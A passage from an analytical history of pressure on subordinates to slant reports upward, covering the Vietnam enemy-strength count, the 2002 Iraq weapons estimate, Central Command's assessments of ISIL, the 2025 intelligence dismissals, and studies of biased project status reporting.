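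Adams thought most captured Viet Cong personnel records were honest, but conceded that some officials probably inflated their numbers to make themselves look more important. The November estimate called a captured figure of 170,000 to 180,000 guerrillas for early 1966 almost certainly exaggerated, and put the current number at 70,000 to 90,000. Adams replied that if the captured figure was right, the guerrillas had declined by 47 to 59 percent, while the population under Viet Cong control had fallen by only 31 percent. He wanted the top of the range raised to at least 120,000.

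### The ceiling of 300,000

Participants at a conference in Honolulu in February 1967 agreed on common methods, but MACV kept its old figures. Blood, in *Intelligence drama three act tragedy*, writes that the two sides had seemed close until MACV's intelligence staff changed leaders. In June Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told both sides to agree on a number for the coming estimate. They could not, and in August the agencies issued an interim paper, *SNIE 14.3 1 67*, with no figures for guerrillas, militia or political workers.

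Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran MACV's order-of-battle section, explained the deadlock to Allen in July. According to Allen, Hawkins said he personally shared the estimate of 500,000, but "our hands are tied; this is a command position", and the total had to stay within 300,000.

In a cable of 20 August, Westmoreland's deputy, General Creighton Abrams, proposed leaving the self-defence and secret self-defence forces out of the estimate. He calculated that including them would bring the total to 420,000 to 431,000, when the press had been told 299,000. "We have been projecting an image of success over the recent months," he wrote, and reporters would draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion" from the increase.

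Carver took a team to Saigon in September to negotiate. On the 10th he cabled Helms that Westmoreland had evidently given his staff instructions "tantamount to direct order" to keep the Viet Cong total below 300,000. The next day Robert Komer, who ran the programme to win control of the countryside, lectured Carver for an hour on the need to protect the image of progress. Carver reported that Komer opposed any figure for the irregulars because it "would produce a politically unacceptable total over 400,000". General Phillip Davidson, MACV's new intelligence chief, called his staff's figures a final offer.

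On 14 September Carver accepted most of MACV's position. The two sides agreed on a total of 249,000 and a separate figure of 85,000 for political workers. They gave no figure for the militia or the Assault Youth.

Witnesses disagree about why Carver gave way. Komer and Adams said Helms had told him to settle. Carver said he had proposed the deal himself, without orders, and Ford found no such order in the CIA's files. But Carver already knew that Helms wanted an agreed figure. In 1992 Helms told Ford that "it didn't mean a damn what particular figures were agreed to". At the time, Helms cared more about another dispute with the military, over whether the bombing of North Vietnam was working.

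### The published estimate

The November estimate put the enemy's military force at 223,000 to 248,000, close to the total agreed in Saigon. Ford's claim that the estimate went well below that agreement rests on a figure of 208,000 at most, which leaves out the administrative troops. Busy readers could easily have missed those troops too, because the conclusions at the front gave numbers only for regular troops and guerrillas. The fuller total came later in the text, with a warning that the whole communist organisation was "considerably greater".

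The drafters wrote that they could not estimate the present size of the militia with any confidence. Adams pointed out that a draft MACV study had done so two months earlier, putting the self-defence forces at about 100,000 people and the secret self-defence forces at 20,000. He thought those figures were probably as good as others in the estimate. He saw "no analytical reason" to omit them and had little sympathy with the "political reasons" that apparently explained the omission.

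Leaving the militia out of the total also distorted calculations of attrition. The estimate acknowledged that some of the enemy's military losses came from groups outside the total, so American officers could subtract dead militia members from a force that had never included them.

The new definitions also made totals from different years hard to compare. The agencies' previous estimate, *NIE 14.3-66*, had given a total of 260,000 to 280,000. The new estimate explained that the categories had changed, but MACV told the press that enemy strength had fallen from 285,000 to 242,000. A CIA officer who saw the draft announcement called it "one of the greatest snow jobs since Potemkin constructed his village".

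Helms told President Johnson on 14 November that he had considered withholding the estimate because its figures differed from earlier ones and could cause controversy. He decided that a charge of bad faith would do more damage. A week later Westmoreland told the National Press Club that enemy strength was steadily declining.

### What the Tet offensive settled

On 30 January 1968, during the Tet holiday, communist forces began attacking 39 of South Vietnam's 44 provincial capitals, Saigon and nearly every allied airfield. Two weeks later Carver asked to reopen the count. He suspected that many of the attackers in the cities came from the secret self-defence forces and other groups that MACV had removed from the record as having "no military significance".

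MACV's own claims now conflicted. It estimated that 77,000 enemy troops had taken part in the offensive and that 38,600 of them had died. A CIA economist's office applied the usual ratio of 1.5 wounded for each death, which implied 57,900 wounded and 96,500 casualties in all, more than the entire attacking force.

In May Helms reported to the White House that the two sides still disagreed. MACV, the DIA and the Pacific command put the enemy at 280,000 to 330,000, and the CIA at 450,000 to 600,000. The CIA's figure included 90,000 to 140,000 irregulars whom the military refused to count.

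Tet strongly supported the argument that irregulars could matter in battle, but it was weak evidence of the enemy's total strength, because an army can attack on a large scale with a fraction of its people. Carver later argued that the enemy's failure to follow up the offensive showed that the figures agreed in Saigon had been about right. Ford thinks the scale of the attack proved them much too low. Neither argument can reliably distinguish between, say, 400,000 and 600,000.

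The count was only one reason that Tet came as a surprise. Bob Layton, an analyst at the CIA's Saigon station, had warned three times in November and December of an all-out offensive. Analysts at headquarters disagreed because they expected Hanoi to continue a long war of attrition, and Carver passed Layton's main warning to the White House with a note questioning its assumptions. Ford mentions no pressure on those analysts to reject the warning, so their disagreement looks more like the result of a shared assumption than pandering.

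The official review of the warnings omitted Carver's note. R. Jack Smith, the CIA's head of analysis, led the review, although he had approved the November estimate and his own analysts had disputed Layton's first warning. The leader of the review's field team recalled that Helms told the examiners not to "rock the boat". Ford attributes the review's mild tone partly to reluctance to investigate a command that was still fighting.

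### The military's case and the libel trial

MACV had a respectable argument about definitions. It meant its count to show the troops American units might have to fight, and adding unarmed villagers to trained soldiers could make the enemy look stronger than it was. In a paper on the dispute, the CIA accepted MACV's categories as "a reasonable definition of the combat threat", though it wanted a wider count for judging the insurgency as a whole. Smith thought the evidence for the higher figure was "spongy" and the Saigon compromise was sensible. As late as June 1966, one group of CIA analysts had found MACV's figures reliable.

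Abrams was also right that newspapers might take a better count to mean that the enemy was growing. But MACV could have published the militia figures on a separate line and explained the change. Its ceiling on the count is hardest to defend, because a dispute over definitions was no reason to fix the total in advance.

In 1982 the CBS documentary *The Uncounted Enemy*, for which Adams was a consultant, accused Westmoreland's command of deception. Westmoreland sued for libel. At the trial Hawkins and General Joseph McChristian, Davidson's predecessor, testified that the limit had been political and that the true number was almost certainly much higher. Allen called MACV's conduct a "prostitution of intelligence". But General Daniel Graham, who had led MACV's estimates team in 1967, had told Congress in 1975 that all the estimates were too high as measures of combat strength, and that Adams's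 was the worst.

Westmoreland dropped the suit in February 1985, before the jury reached a verdict, so the court never decided whether he had deceived anyone. CBS paid him no damages and said it had never meant to suggest that he was unpatriotic or disloyal in performing his duties as he saw them. The historian Edwin Moïse notes that the case released a huge amount of evidence.

### Publicity, loyalty and careers

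The best-documented motive is fear of publicity. Abrams and Komer expressed it, and so did Ellsworth Bunker, the US ambassador in Saigon, who warned the White House in October 1967 that the effect would be "devastating" if word leaked that the enemy seemed stronger than ever. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, told Johnson in November that "the danger is press will latch on to previous underestimate".

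Hawkins's remark about a command position shows loyalty or obedience. According to Allen, Graham made a similar remark, admitting that "of course" he had not believed the figure of 300,000. That evidence is weaker because it rests on Allen's memory, and Ford dates the admission to 1967 in one place and 1984 in another.

The evidence that anyone changed the count to protect a career is much weaker. Ford suggests that Helms wanted to keep his access to policymakers, but offers this as his own view. Rostow asked Allen more than once whose side he was on, which could make an analyst worry about his future, but nobody is known to have threatened an analyst over the count. Carver and Helms endorsed a total far below what their own analysts believed, which resembles pandering, but their reasons seem to have been mainly institutional.

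Latham presents the episode as a clear case of career concerns, in which the president wanted accurate information and his administration did not ask for favorable reports. But according to Ford, Rostow asked the CIA in September 1967 for a list of only positive developments. Allen's office refused, and another office prepared it. Helms wrote in an attached note that the list was not a true picture of the war, but Rostow removed the note before giving the list to Johnson. A ceiling on the count imposed from above is also closer to an order than to the unspoken incentive in Latham's model.

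### The dissenters and Carver's briefing

Adams protested inside the CIA, later left, and published his accusations in *Harper's* in 1975. Ford thinks Adams generally did better research than his colleagues but damaged his case by overstating it. Allen considered resigning after the Saigon agreement but stayed on as Carver's deputy. Davidson had replaced McChristian by September 1967. Ford doesn't say McChristian's views were the reason, and Komer thought Davidson was the more capable officer. Graham, who had defended the ceiling, rose to lead the DIA, though that doesn't show his stance on the count helped him.

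Carver had usually been more optimistic about the war than his colleagues. On 25 March 1968 he gave a bleak account of it to a group of senior advisers known as the Wise Men, most of whom then urged Johnson to stop the bombing and negotiate. Carver repeated the briefing for Johnson, at his request, on 27 March. Latham dates this to 1969, though Johnson was out of office for most of that year, and describes two newly appointed CIA analysts presenting alternative estimates of enemy numbers. In Ford's account, the briefers were Carver, who had been briefing the defence secretary every week since 1966, and an Army general, William DePuy. Carver spoke mainly about communist strategy, control of the countryside and the weakness of the South Vietnamese government.

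Latham quotes Carver as saying that he saw the president's face darken and afterwards thought, "There's a nice, promising career shot to hell." But Johnson shook his hand and thanked him warmly, and Carver still held the same post in 1970. Four days after they met, the president announced a reduction in the bombing and said that he would not seek re-election. By then Tet had shaken the administration's confidence and several of Johnson's advisers had already turned against the war, so his courtesy doesn't show how he would have reacted to a count of 500,000 the previous autumn.

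## Disputed pressure on US analysts, from Iraq in 2002 to the dismissals of 2025

During the Vietnam dispute, officers recorded the ceiling on the enemy count in cables that historians can read. Nobody has found a comparable order behind the 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons, although it was wrong on almost every important point. Investigators have had to judge whether pressure can distort reports without anyone giving an instruction.

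### The estimate of October 2002

In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, the US intelligence agencies wrote in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and could have a bomb by the end of the decade. They said it had biological weapons and mobile plants to make them. They also believed it was producing chemical weapons again, probably had a stockpile of up to 500 metric tons, and was developing drones probably meant to deliver biological agents.

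After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons. It found no evidence that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear programme after 1991, no stockpiles of biological weapons or mobile plants for making them, and no substantial chemical stockpiles. The agencies had been right about little except that some Iraqi missiles exceeded the United Nations range limit.

President George W. Bush appointed a commission under Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, to explain the error. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) begins with the hypothesis that Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction, which it considers reasonable because Iraq had used chemical weapons, hidden weapons programmes and failed to account for old stocks. The agencies had also underestimated Iraq before. In late 1990 they thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear bomb until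 the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they learned that its programme had been much further along. Over time, analysts began to demand proof that Iraq had no weapons, and some treated contrary evidence as a sign of concealment.

Most US intelligence agencies believed that Iraq wanted some aluminium tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. But the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the new tubes were also for rockets, analysts called this a cover story, and after that almost nothing Iraq said or did could count against the centrifuge theory.

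Nearly all the information about mobile biological plants came from one source, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. Serious doubts about him spread within the agencies before the war. Nobody passed them on to Secretary of State Colin Powell, who was trying to remove weak claims from his speech to the United Nations.

### Shared assumptions or unspoken pressure

The Senate intelligence committee, which investigated first, blamed poor analysis, poor management, inadequate collection and "group think" rather than pressure from the administration, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004). The WMD Commission also found no evidence of political pressure, and analysts universally told it that pressure had not changed their judgements. But it added that the analysts had worked in an environment that "did not encourage skepticism about the conventional wisdom."

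The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that shared assumptions explain most of the error. Intelligence services in France and Germany, whose governments opposed the war, also believed that Iraq had banned weapons, so American politics could not be the source of that belief. US analysts had also held it under President Clinton. When the Bush administration pressed the CIA's analysts hard on alleged ties between Iraq and al-Qaeda, they mostly resisted. Jervis thought that, on the evidence they had, the analysts' conclusion about the weapons was more plausible than the truth, which was that Saddam Hussein had destroyed his stocks and then kept obstructing inspectors.

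The analysts' ordinary methods would have helped such a belief survive. Gregory Treverton notes in his foreword to *Analytic Culture in the US Intelligence Community* that analysts most often started from earlier analysis, which biased them towards confirming it.

Critics of the inquiries replied that analysts who know which answer is welcome don't need to be ordered to give it. Slate complained that the commission described anything short of a blunt instruction as "tunnel vision" or reliance on prevailing assumptions. It pointed out that the commissioners needed the president, who had appointed them, to adopt their reforms. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) faulted the commission for ignoring a lawsuit by an analyst who said that his CIA superiors had insisted he falsify his reporting and had removed him when he refused. The article conceded that his claims might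 be wrong, but it also cited a Los Angeles Times editorial that said intelligence staff had told the paper's reporters before the war that they were being pushed to support the administration's claims.

Silberman said the commission had no authority to consider how policymakers used the intelligence, according to The Vindicator's *INTELLIGENCE Report*. The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls* objected that the commission therefore did not examine whether Bush and his aides had misrepresented the intelligence they received.

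The analysts' denials are good evidence against threats and explicit instructions, but weaker evidence against unspoken pressure, which can affect analysts without their noticing, as Jack Davis observed of the Cuban estimates. This possibility also makes the critics' theory hard to disprove, because critics can say that nearly any analyst who denies feeling pressure failed to notice it.

The foreign services' mistake strongly suggests that analysts would have believed Iraq had the weapons without any pressure, but it is weaker evidence of how certain they should have been. In 1997 the agencies had seen "no firm evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and by 2002 most of them said with moderate confidence that it was. UN inspectors had left and Iraq had tried to buy the tubes, so politics need not have caused the change. But a president who plainly expected to hear of a threat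 gave analysts little reason to look for weaknesses in their case. Jervis himself conceded that a wish to avoid choosing between professional standards and pleasing policymakers may have biased the analysts.

The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the judgement that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. According to the Arms Control Association, the bureau's head, Carl Ford, talked to senior administration officials before the invasion about the possibility that Iraq had not done so.

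The evidence that analysts were discouraged is clearer for the period after the war. OnTheIssues (2005), a website that collects politicians' records, reproduces the commission's conclusion that the CIA took too long to admit its error and that its weapons centre "actively discouraged analysts from investigating errors." An organisation can behave this way to protect its reputation even if nobody pressed it to make the original mistake.

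### Alarm in the president's daily briefs

The president also received the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles on current intelligence. The WMD Commission saw a limited selection of the articles about Iraq. Their titles were sometimes more alarming than the text supported. Some articles cited several sources for information that came very heavily from one, and some used information from a known fabricator months after an official warning about him.

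Repetition made the evidence look stronger. Suppose a president starts with even odds that Iraq has mobile weapons plants, and one source's account should double those odds, raising the probability to 67%. If the account appears in five briefs and he treats each as independent evidence, he will double the odds five times and reach 97%.

Policymakers could add to the repetition by asking a briefer for more on a subject, because the agencies typically answered with another article of the same kind. The commission warned that the resulting volume could persuade other readers that the subject was more important than it was. This can happen even when analysts write nothing they doubt.

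The commission also suggested a motive, writing that the daily reports seemed to be "selling" intelligence to keep customers, "or at least the First Customer, interested." This differs from pandering, because a writer who wants to hold the president's attention has a reason to exaggerate a threat whether or not the president already believes in it. But the commission inferred the motive from the articles, and a format of short texts and bold headlines would leave out doubts even if the writers had no such aim.

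The White House (2005) later used the commission's work to argue that Bush had not seen a different picture from Congress. The commission had found that the intelligence in the briefs was not "markedly different" from the estimate, but it had also called the briefs "more alarmist and less nuanced". The White House quoted that description too.

### The complaint at Central Command

Superiors welcomed reports of a threat from Iraq in 2002, but twelve years later those at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, welcomed reports of progress. The Islamic State of Iraq and the Levant (ISIL) captured the city of Mosul in June 2014, and the United States began bombing the group in August. The command's analysts had to assess the Iraqi army as well as the enemy. Since American troops were training and advising that army, an unfavorable assessment of it also reflected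 badly on the command.

In May 2015 an analyst complained to the DIA's inspector general that US Central Command's senior intelligence leaders were imposing a "false narrative" in which Iraqi forces performed well and ISIL struggled. A second complainant made similar charges. The leaders, Major General Steven Grove and two civilian officials, denied the charges. The commander, General Lloyd Austin, also denied them and told investigators, "You're not going to win if you don't have the right information."

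The Defense Department's Inspector General and a task force of three Republican House members investigated separately. The House Joint Task Force (2016) found that Central Command's intelligence was consistently more optimistic than that of other agencies. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017) did not substantiate allegations of intentional or systematic distortion.

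| | House task force | Inspector General |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Ten people at the command, for nearly 25 hours in all, and a telephone call with the complainant | 120 witnesses, in 152 interviews under oath |
| Documents | Part of the intelligence it had requested | More than 17 million files searched by computer, and a random sample of 140 reports |
| Main comparison | The command's assessments with other agencies' in four campaigns | First drafts with final versions |
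| Analysts and managers who reported attempts to distort or suppress analysis | 40% of 125 respondents | 45 of 119 respondents, or 38% |

In the same annual questionnaire, more than half of the respondents also said that the command's procedures and organisation hampered objective analysis. Of the 71 written comments, 32 alleged distortion to fit a positive story. The survey ran from August to October 2015, as newspapers were starting to report the dispute, and the coverage may have affected some answers. Still, the results were significantly worse than at other agencies and commands.

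The task force had limited access. Defense Department officials sat in on its interviews, and four analysts declined to take part. The task force suspected that some of them feared reprisals, but it did not know why they declined. Its members were also all Republicans, and the reports they were reviewing described President Obama's campaign against ISIL.

### What the count of edits could detect

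The Inspector General's investigators selected 140 of 1,301 reports and found first and final versions of 137. Editors had changed the tone of 32 reports, in 60 places. Thirty of those edits made ISIL look weaker and 15 made it look stronger. Seven made the Iraqi forces look stronger and eight made them look weaker.

The Inspector General tested the difference in the ISIL edits at a 90% confidence level and found it not statistically significant. If each edit were an independent coin toss, a split this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. But edits in the same report often come from the same editor on the same day, so they are not independent, and the Inspector General was right to use a stricter test. It therefore remains unclear whether the edits leaned one way.

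A second measure, investigators' judgement of each report's overall tone, gave the opposite result. Nine reports became more favourable to ISIL between first draft and final version, and five became less favourable. The Inspector General called that difference statistically significant, though it is based on only 14 reports.

The count also missed some ways a report can become more optimistic. Investigators did not count new paragraphs or slides, because they could not tell whether these contained new intelligence or a changed view of old intelligence. They also could not count what an analyst had decided not to write. In 31 of the 32 reports with changes of tone, they could not tell from the documents why an editor had made the change.

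### How both findings can be true

The investigations differed more about the people who approved the reports than about the reports themselves. Several outside officials told the Inspector General that the command's assessments matched their own. Others found the assessments more optimistic than theirs, though still reasonable. One official in the campaign placed them at the "most aspirational side of the spectrum" of feasible judgements. Reports can be optimistic in this way without anyone intending to deceive.

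One possible cause is that bad news had to meet a higher standard of proof, as some analysts alleged. Suppose analysts have five reports that Iraqi units held their ground and five that units fled, each 75% likely to be true. If editors require 70% confidence for good news and 90% for bad news, the commander reads of five successes and no failures. Every sentence he reads is honest, and comparing the drafts with the edited versions would not reveal the bias if the analysts knew the rule and left the failures out of their drafts.

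The Inspector General found something close to this in the treatment of field reports. Grove gave great weight to the views of American commanders and troops who worked with the Iraqi forces. His deputy, Gregory Ryckman, told an analyst never to comment on certain Iraqi actions without confirmation from headquarters in the field, then softened "never" to "very seldom". The Americans in the field had information that the analysts lacked, but they were also describing the results of their own work. The task force heard of no case in which their reports had made an assessment more pessimistic.

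The leaders said many edits were meant to introduce military terms and make the language less emotional. Editors changed "flee" to "leave" and "slow progress" to "deliberate progress". The Inspector General found no written list of banned words, and some words that analysts believed were banned appeared in final reports. Editors often worked at night and rarely explained their changes, so analysts had to guess the reasons.

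The Inspector General concluded that some analysts had then stopped submitting assessments they thought would conflict with their leaders' story. One division leader said there were only so many times a person could "get lit up by a three-star" before looking for less inflammatory wording.

In one incident, a staff officer's revised slides reached the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before Austin or Grove had seen them. Austin criticised Grove because the slides differed from what Grove had just told a congressional delegation, and Grove rebuked the officer in front of a large audience. The Inspector General did not consider the criticism unfair, since the leaders should have known about the change first. The leaders had meant to object to being surprised, but some analysts took the criticism as punishment for describing ISIL's success, and staff learned to avoid unwelcome conclusions.

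This is evidence that fear of a superior's reaction affected some reports, but it does not show how many, or whether analysts feared losing a promotion rather than another public rebuke. Several witnesses believed that Austin disliked bad news, while others said he accepted it.

Some of the optimism that officials expressed in public did not come from the analysts' reports. In early 2015 Austin told Congress that ISIL was in a "defensive crouch". Senior intelligence leaders at the command told the task force that this description did not reflect their best assessments at the time. ISIL captured the city of Ramadi that May, about a week after an official declared that the group was losing ground.

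### Analysts' accounts of avoiding conflict

Researchers at RAND, a policy institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, interviewed nearly a dozen current and former intelligence officials and policymakers for *Has Trust in the U.S. Intelligence Community Eroded?* The Intercept reports that they concluded policymakers most often introduce bias to minimise the appearance of dissent, while intelligence agencies tend to introduce it by censoring themselves. Agencies have an incentive to win favourable reactions from policymakers in order to stay relevant.

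Former officials described open and unspoken pressure during Trump's first term. One recalled that when analysts planned to report Russian interference in an election, policymakers insisted on adding something about another country, such as Iran. Another said the agencies tired of being bullied and withdrew. Analysts also did not want to be accused of belonging to a "deep state" hostile to the president.

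The study found similar habits under Obama. It quotes John Gentry, a former DIA analyst, who said superiors had told analysts to avoid terms that might prompt criticism of the administration's policy. He also described "politicization by omission", in which regular updates left out subjects because the results might displease superiors.

These accounts show that self-censorship occurs under both parties, but not how common it is. The interviewees were few, some were anonymous, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk. The study's figures also need checking, because it reports that more than 65% of respondents at Central Command believed their analysis had been distorted or suppressed, while the two investigations put the share at 38% and 40%.

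### The dismissals of 2025

In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law, to deport Venezuelans whom his administration accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. He said the gang was acting at the direction of Venezuela's government. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the intelligence agencies' joint assessments, examined that claim in a memorandum of 7 April, *Venezuela: Examining Regime Ties to Tren de Aragua*. The council judged that Venezuela's government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. Analysts at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) agreed in part but thought that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members reach the country.

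The New York Times reported that Joe Kent, then acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had asked the council to rethink an earlier assessment. He later asked for some rewriting so that nobody could use the document against Gabbard or the president. The council kept its main judgement. In May, about a week after the memorandum became public, Gabbard removed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence, and officials cited whistleblowers' complaints that Collins was politically biased.

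The other dismissal followed the US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June. Trump said they had obliterated the sites. In a preliminary assessment that leaked within days, the DIA judged that the strikes had set Iran's programme back by only a few months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stressed that the agency had low confidence in the assessment, and the CIA's director said new intelligence showed that some facilities would take years to rebuild. In August Hegseth dismissed the DIA's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Officials gave "loss of confidence" as the reason, without elaborating.

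The order of events makes retaliation plausible in both cases, and Kent's messages further support it in the Venezuelan case. But the administration may also have been angry about leaks, or have believed its own complaints of bias. Hegseth removed two other senior officers on the same day as Kruse, and neither had produced the Iran assessment. Both assessments contradicted the president, and none of this shows that the analysts were wrong or that they changed their conclusions under pressure.

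The dismissals could still affect later reports. An analyst who cannot tell whether a superior lost his job over a conclusion, a leak or a suspicion of disloyalty can reduce all three risks by writing less that the president might object to. Researchers would need drafts and finished assessments from before and after the dismissals to test for this, but the agencies keep those documents classified. The smaller output of inspectors general in 2026 is weak evidence about intelligence analysts, because those offices do different work.

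### Standards, ombudsmen and recorded dissent

Since 2007, Intelligence Community Directive 203 has required analysts across the agencies to describe the quality of their sources, state their uncertainty and consider alternatives. If analysts had followed these standards properly in 2002, they would have exposed how much of the case for Iraq's biological weapons came from Curveball. The standards would have done less to counter the shared belief that made his stories credible, since analysts can list alternatives without taking them seriously.

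At Central Command, both sides appealed to the standards. The first complainant said leaders used them to question assessments "with a bias towards a pre-cooked outcome". Ryckman said his changes were good analytic practice. Editors can legitimately demand better evidence if they demand it equally for good and bad news. But the standards apply to one report at a time, and people can detect an uneven burden of proof only by comparing many reports, including those editors rejected.

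Davis wrote the paper *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations* for the CIA in January 2003, during the dispute over Iraq and al-Qaeda. He warned analysts against calling every demanding review politicisation, but noted that policymakers raise or lower the standard of proof to suit their plans. One critic told an analyst that his evidence of an unwelcome development "couldn't get a murder-one conviction in an American court". When officials wanted to keep a suspected threat under discussion, they argued that a lack of evidence did not disprove it. Davis counted an assessment as politicised if conspicuously careless work gave it a political slant, even when nobody intended one. Under that definition, the Inspector General's finding about intention at Central Command would not settle whether its assessments were politicised.

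An ombudsman lets analysts raise such concerns outside their chain of command. The DIA had one during the Central Command dispute, but the Inspector General recommended that the agency explain the role to new analysts so they would know whom to contact. The task force wanted the ombudsman to have more power. It was also troubled that senior intelligence officials had taken no visible steps to improve conditions at the command in response to the complaint or the survey results.

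Recorded dissent lets readers see disagreements that an agreed text would hide. The Iraq estimate recorded dissents, but it ran to 90 pages, and its summary included fewer warnings than the full text. The WMD Commission warned that the phrase "most agencies believe" could hide the fact that a dissenting agency had more expertise than the majority. The Energy Department, which had the government's leading centrifuge experts, doubted that the aluminium tubes were for centrifuges, but its view counted no more than that of an agency without such experts.

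Dissenting can also bring an analyst to a superior's attention. At Central Command, special arrangements ensured that Grove would hear if his analysts wanted to dissent formally from another agency's report. A director has good reason to know about such a disagreement in advance, but the arrangements also discouraged dissent from any analyst who already feared Grove's reaction.

The Venezuela memorandum did much of what the standards require. It stated a clear judgement with a probability and recorded the FBI's partial disagreement, and its conclusion did not change after a request for a rewrite. But the standards govern only the content of assessments, and they did not protect Collins and Langan-Riekhof from removal by the director they worked for.

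## Bad news in companies and at NASA

Files on intelligence disputes can contain drafts and cables, but they rarely show how much an author wanted promotion. Researchers who study companies have asked people directly how much they wanted it, and compared the answers with how well those people kept their superiors informed.

### Ambition and trust

In *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies* (1962), William Read studied 52 middle managers and their immediate superiors at three large companies. Both members of each pair judged how difficult various problems had been in the manager's job. Read measured accuracy by how closely their answers matched, reasoning that they should be similar if the manager had kept his superior informed. He also measured how much each manager wanted promotion, how much he trusted his superior and how much influence he thought the superior had over his career.

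The managers who most wanted promotion tended to be the least accurate. The correlation was −0.41, so differences in ambition accounted for about 17% of the differences in accuracy. With only 52 pairs, a true correlation as weak as −0.15 or as strong as −0.61 would also fit the data. The link was stronger where managers distrusted their superiors and, less clearly, where superiors had more influence over their careers.

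Read's measure could not show that anyone had hidden a problem. An ambitious manager might have found his work easier than his superior thought it was, and a superior might have forgotten what he had been told.

Athanassiades (1973) also found more distortion among subordinates who had a strong drive to rise or felt insecure. O'Reilly and Roberts (1974) ran laboratory experiments in which people chose what to pass on to someone above, below or level with them. Participants sent more favourable and less unfavourable information upward, especially to a superior they distrusted. When the two researchers surveyed employees about Read's three factors, trust mattered most and ambition mattered little.

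These studies are about half a century old, most were small, and later results conflict. *Why Do Subordinates Lie To Their Superiors?* (Hubbell, 2000) reports that a 1980 study by Gaines found that ambitious subordinates distorted less, the opposite of Read's result. Hubbell gave 99 employees of four American companies a hypothetical situation involving a co-worker and company supplies, and asked how likely they were to send a superior each of five messages, from the plain truth to a distorted account. Ambition had almost no effect on their choices. Employees who trusted their superiors were less likely to choose vague or distorted messages or to change the subject, but not significantly more likely to choose the truth.

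Hubbell's scenario was a weak test of career concerns because the bad news was mainly about a colleague, so an ambitious employee could have reported it without admitting a failure of his own. Surveys about real projects address Read's question more directly. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* describes a survey of about 250 team members on state government projects, in which people with higher career aspirations were more likely to misreport. That supports Read, although the researchers relied on people's accounts of their own conduct.

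### Status reports on software projects

Those team members worked on information technology, where executives depend heavily on status reports. These reports compare a project's cost, schedule and quality with the plan, often by rating the project green, yellow or red. Most executives cannot inspect half-written software themselves, so a project can look healthy until shortly before its launch.

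The best-known estimate of how often project managers slant status reports comes from Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007), in *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*. They estimated that 60% of reports are biased, with optimistic bias about twice as common as pessimistic bias. That would make roughly 40% of all reports too optimistic and 20% too pessimistic.

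The figure rests on limited evidence. MIT Sloan Management Review attributes it to a review of the records of 56 experienced project managers. But Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting*, say the work grew out of a simulation model based on the opinions of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 managers. Keil was an author of all three publications. Nobody had compared a large set of reports with the actual state of the projects, and Keil and colleagues acknowledge that the exact frequency of misreporting is unknown.

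Bias also combines with honest mistakes. Snow and Keil (2002), in *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports*, distinguish a manager's errors in judging a project from the bias he adds when reporting on it. Suppose a project is six weeks late, but the manager thinks it is four weeks late because one team has not yet admitted a delay. If he subtracts two weeks to reassure his superiors, he will report a two-week delay. If he adds two weeks out of caution, he will report the correct figure by accident. Because managers often learn of problems late, optimism tends to enlarge their errors while pessimism tends to cancel them, so the most accurate reports may come from pessimists.

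An executive also has more trouble correcting for optimistic bias than pessimistic bias. If 40 of 100 projects are in trouble and managers report half of those as healthy, the executive sees 20 red projects and 80 green ones. By investigating the red ones, he finds 20 troubled projects but misses the other 20. Even if he knows that one green report in four is false, he does not know which ones to doubt. If managers instead report half of the healthy projects as troubled, he sees 70 red projects and 30 green ones. He wastes time investigating 30 healthy projects, but he finds all 40 that need help.

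In 2009, Charalambos Iacovou, Ronald Thompson and Jeff Smith, who also worked on the 2014 study, published a survey of 561 project managers about their reports to executives. Optimistic bias reduced the quality of the reports, and projects with better reporting performed better. The executive's power, the manager's trust in the executive and the quality of the executive's communication directly affected how selectively managers reported. The survey's definition of power included the executive's influence over the manager's future career, which was strongly associated with optimistic reports.

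The survey recorded each manager's account of one relationship at one point in time, so it cannot fully separate cause from effect. A troubled project may lead a manager both to slant his reports and to distrust the executive. But some interviewees described the career concern directly. One said that advising an executive vice president to stop a project he had championed for years would be "career suicide, to be honest." Another said he had written many reports and raised problems as far up as he could, until his superiors took him to lunch, thanked him and told him they no longer needed him.

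Power was only one influence on reporting. Anandasivam and Premm (2009), in *Biased project status reports*, surveyed 91 people who had worked on systems for government agencies and found more bias in projects that were large, important or weakly controlled. Large projects are more embarrassing to lose, but they are also harder to judge, so honest error could explain some of that pattern.

Weak control may encourage bias, so Keil and colleagues tested whether audits reduce it. They interviewed 95 people connected with nine audited projects in one American state, where an oversight board could cut off a project's money. On some projects, the staff thought the auditors' scrutiny was unfair and began to report defensively. The auditors took this as deception or incompetence and asked for more information, which made the staff still more guarded.

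That finding is compatible with Latham's model, in which people pander less when their reports are likely to be verified, because these auditors relied partly on reports and answers from the people they were checking. The interviews also had no comparison group of unaudited projects, so misreporting might have been worse without the audits.

### Loss across layers

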